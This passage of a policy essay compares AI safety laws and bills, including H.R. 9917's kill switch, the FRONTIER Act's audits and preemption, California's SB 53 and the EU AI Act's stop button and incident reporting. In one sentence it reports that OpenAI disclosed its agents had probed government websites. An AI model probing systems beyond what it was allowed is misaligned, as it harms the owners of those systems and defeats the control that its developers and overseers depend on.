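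Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found bipartisan interest in several AI proposals, including mandatory kill switches, but called the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain.

### The FRONTIER Act's broader approach

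Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a more extensive bill on the same day as Lieu's. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is mainly a management rule. Large frontier developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they had followed it.

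An audit of this kind can reward modest promises. A company that promised ten difficult tests and completed nine might look worse than one that promised three easy tests and completed all three. The bill partly deals with this by directing a new official in the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year.

It also requires the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The requirement applies to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The verifier would also examine models that developers use only internally, which H.R. 9917 does not clearly cover.

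A verifier could lose its licence for approving a model whose safety measures turned out to be inadequate, but could keep it if it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, although the developer would still choose which verifier to hire. A verifier might also recommend many unnecessary measures to protect itself.

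Under the American definition of adequate safety measures, a developer must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model offers $50 billion in benefits and carries $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm, and a $100 million safety measure would cut that harm to $5 billion. The developer would meet the definition without the measure. Britain's duty to do what is reasonably practicable would require the measure, because it would prevent $5 billion in expected harm for $100 million. The American definition therefore requires less safety work for more useful models, unless the Commerce Department adds stricter requirements.

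The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with the option of renewal. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

If Congress passed both bills unchanged, these powers could conflict with Homeland Security's. The FRONTIER Act makes its own procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly refers to it. H.R. 9917 does not refer to it. A developer could therefore challenge a Homeland Security order on that ground, and the model might keep running while lawyers argued over which department had authority.

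### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

States may require more than a federal floor but not more than a federal ceiling, though a company can still exceed a ceiling by choice. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets.

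The ceiling would leave in place generally applicable laws, state rules that protect children, and most rules for businesses that use AI. It might also leave in place a state law that required developers to have a shutdown system, because shutdown is not one of the three areas.

Supporters of a ceiling argue that developers should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. In an announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for offering uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said at a December panel that states might define AI products differently and that the cost would hurt small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

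This argument has some merit for safety as well as cost. If two states require the same incident report in different formats, the second report takes up engineers' time without revealing anything new. But frontier laws apply to a few very large companies, which can handle this duplication more easily than most. Schruers's group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

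Opponents of a ceiling want states to be able to respond when Congress does not. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, told the same panel that states can test different approaches. He objected to a proposal to block state rules for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that Congress should identify the strongest state protections and match them.

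A low ceiling is the greater danger to safety incentives. In the spending model, a minimum of 3 had no effect by itself, but a minimum of 6 greatly reduced expected harm. If Congress set a ceiling at 3, no state could require 6 unless Congress acted again to raise the ceiling. If Congress set a floor instead, one large state could require more, and a developer might meet that requirement nationwide rather than maintain separate systems.

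Lieu has said he would reject a federal ceiling. Trahan has moved in the same direction, releasing an outline on November 19 that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Courts would still have to make difficult comparisons under a federal floor. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but define incidents narrowly, while federal law allows 72 hours but covers many more events. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. Congress could avoid some disputes by specifying that each requirement be compared separately.

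### State laws that hold developers to their own plans

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law also created a system for reporting critical safety incidents and extended whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. Mondaq reported that New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

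These are management rules. They resemble the American process safety standard more than the British safety case, because a developer writes its own plan and does not need state approval before releasing a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described published safety frameworks as the centre of an emerging consensus, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

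*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Lawmakers may lock in ineffective methods if they set rules early, but may leave the public exposed if they wait. The law therefore lets companies use their own expertise to manage risks but requires them to disclose evidence, which the government can use to check their claims and write better rules later.

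The method works only if somebody can check the evidence. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, objected that the law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Ziosi and colleagues regard the law as a critical first step but want California to strengthen its capacity to assess AI systems.

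Making a company's voluntary promises enforceable gives it more reason to keep them, since breaking one can now bring a penalty as well as bad publicity, but also more reason to promise less. A vague commitment to "appropriate testing" carries less legal risk than a commitment to run a particular test every month. Regulators could limit this by requiring companies to include measurable thresholds in their frameworks and explain any commitment they remove.

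The frameworks may also matter in lawsuits. A developer cannot present its plan as a government certificate of safety, because the state has not approved it. But a victim could use a broken promise in the plan as evidence that the developer knew what it should have done. This gives the developer a reason to follow its plan and another reason to be cautious about what it promises.

California's SB 813 adds voluntary audits, which may help a developer in court but do not remove its reason to prevent harm.

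### Europe's stop button and its rules for large models

The EU AI Act includes a stop-button requirement, but it applies to "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, rather than to every powerful model. The designer must enable the people overseeing the system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Because the requirement allows other methods, it is mainly a performance rule. Like H.R. 9917, it sets no time limit for stopping.

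The reference to a safe state improves on a bare duty to shut down, because cutting power to an AI system that controls equipment may leave the equipment in a dangerous position. According to The National Law Review, the EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no experience yet to show whether companies treat the stop button as a substitute for better safeguards.

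Separate EU rules cover the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These are management rules, since the developer chooses most of the methods.

Under the reporting duty, a company may report only the incidents that fit the legal definition. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research group LawAI, states that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. OpenAI also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the law covers may partly explain this. It recommends interpreting the duty more broadly and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports.

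OpenAI's conduct suggests that a reporting rule needs to define clearly what must be reported and give companies a reason to report doubtful cases. Aviation regulators gave pilots such a reason by protecting those who promptly reported their own mistakes. OpenAI's conduct does not show that the EU law reduced reporting, because the company might have reported even less without it.

Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that meets a mandatory safety requirement can still be liable for a defective product, unless the requirement itself caused the defect. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to do more than the law requires. If a victim shows that the product broke a relevant requirement, courts presume it was defective, which makes the lawsuit easier to win.

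| Law or bill | Main type of rule | What compliance means for lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Performance rule without numerical limits | No defence in the introduced text |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Management rule with outside assessment | The clause overriding state laws leaves generally applicable law in place |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Management rules | The company's framework is not a government certificate of safety |
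| California SB 813 | Voluntary audit of a company's controls | Relevant but not conclusive |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Mixed, with a performance rule for stopping | No general defence, and a breach can help the victim |
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Management rule | No general defence under product liability law |

### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Many leading developers had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, before California's SB 53 required them to. The law may have required little new work from those companies, much like the strength test for mower shields. The law's main effect may have been to make existing promises harder to break.

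Anthropic's actions are consistent with the concern that companies will promise less. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

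The timing alone does not show that SB 53 caused Anthropic to drop the pledge. A company that worries about falling behind its rivals has a reason to drop such a pledge even if no law enforces it. In the same revision, Anthropic also added regular risk reports and a published plan for safety work, so its framework became more demanding in some respects and less demanding in another. A regulator that counted only documents would have recorded an improvement.

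Developers also took costly steps that no statute specifically ordered. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). The Associated Press reported a further pause in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed government websites. Anthropic suspended some of its higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

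These pauses count against a simple version of Thierer's claim, in which companies do only what the government requires. They also suggest that a developer may stop work only after something has gone wrong. Both companies faced public criticism and possible new laws, so they may have paused partly to prevent stricter regulation. SB 53 could also have contributed, since it requires a company to keep any promise to pause that remains in its framework.

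None of this evidence can isolate the effect of SB 53, because the law covered most of the leading American developers at once, while their models became more capable and competition intensified. Researchers could learn more by removing the dates from old and new frameworks and asking independent experts to score how specific and demanding each commitment is. They could then compare companies just above and below the law's size limits, although there may be too few for a precise answer.

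### Whether weak laws displace stronger ones

A weak law could do harm even if it makes no company less careful, because it could satisfy the public's demand for action. Legislators could claim to have dealt with AI safety, and companies could point to the existing law when someone proposed a stricter one. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a related concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. He said the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it focused only on the largest and most expensive models.

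A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. SB 53 came too late to have caused SB 1047 to fail, though critics can describe it as a weak law replacing a strong one. The realistic alternative to SB 53 in 2025 may have been no law at all.

Events in Utah support that explanation. Fiefia's 2026 bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much like SB 53. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opponents of regulation do not always accept a modest law to avoid a stronger one.

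California's law also seems to have encouraged more legislation. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and California added SB 813 a year later. The evidence companies disclose under these laws could help legislators justify stricter requirements, particularly if it reveals dangers the companies have not controlled.

Members of Congress kept proposing stronger measures after Lieu introduced H.R. 9917. Bills introduced in September would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would ban superintelligent AI, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed that the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews,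 CISA Resources* reported that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model.

These bills are limited evidence, because introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, and H.R. 9917 has not yet become law. A better test would be whether members who voted for a kill switch law later opposed audits or mandatory reviews by arguing that Congress had already acted. Lieu, at least, does not treat his bill as sufficient, since he is drafting another, on AI testing, auditing and disclosure.

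Weak laws are most likely to block stronger ones when they bar states from adding requirements. ARI argued against using SB 53 as a federal standard, citing its lack of verification. If Congress adopted a similar standard and barred states from adding to it, states could not supply the missing checks. H.R. 9917 contains no such bar, so a state could add a stopping time or a regular test while Congress decided whether to require one nationally.
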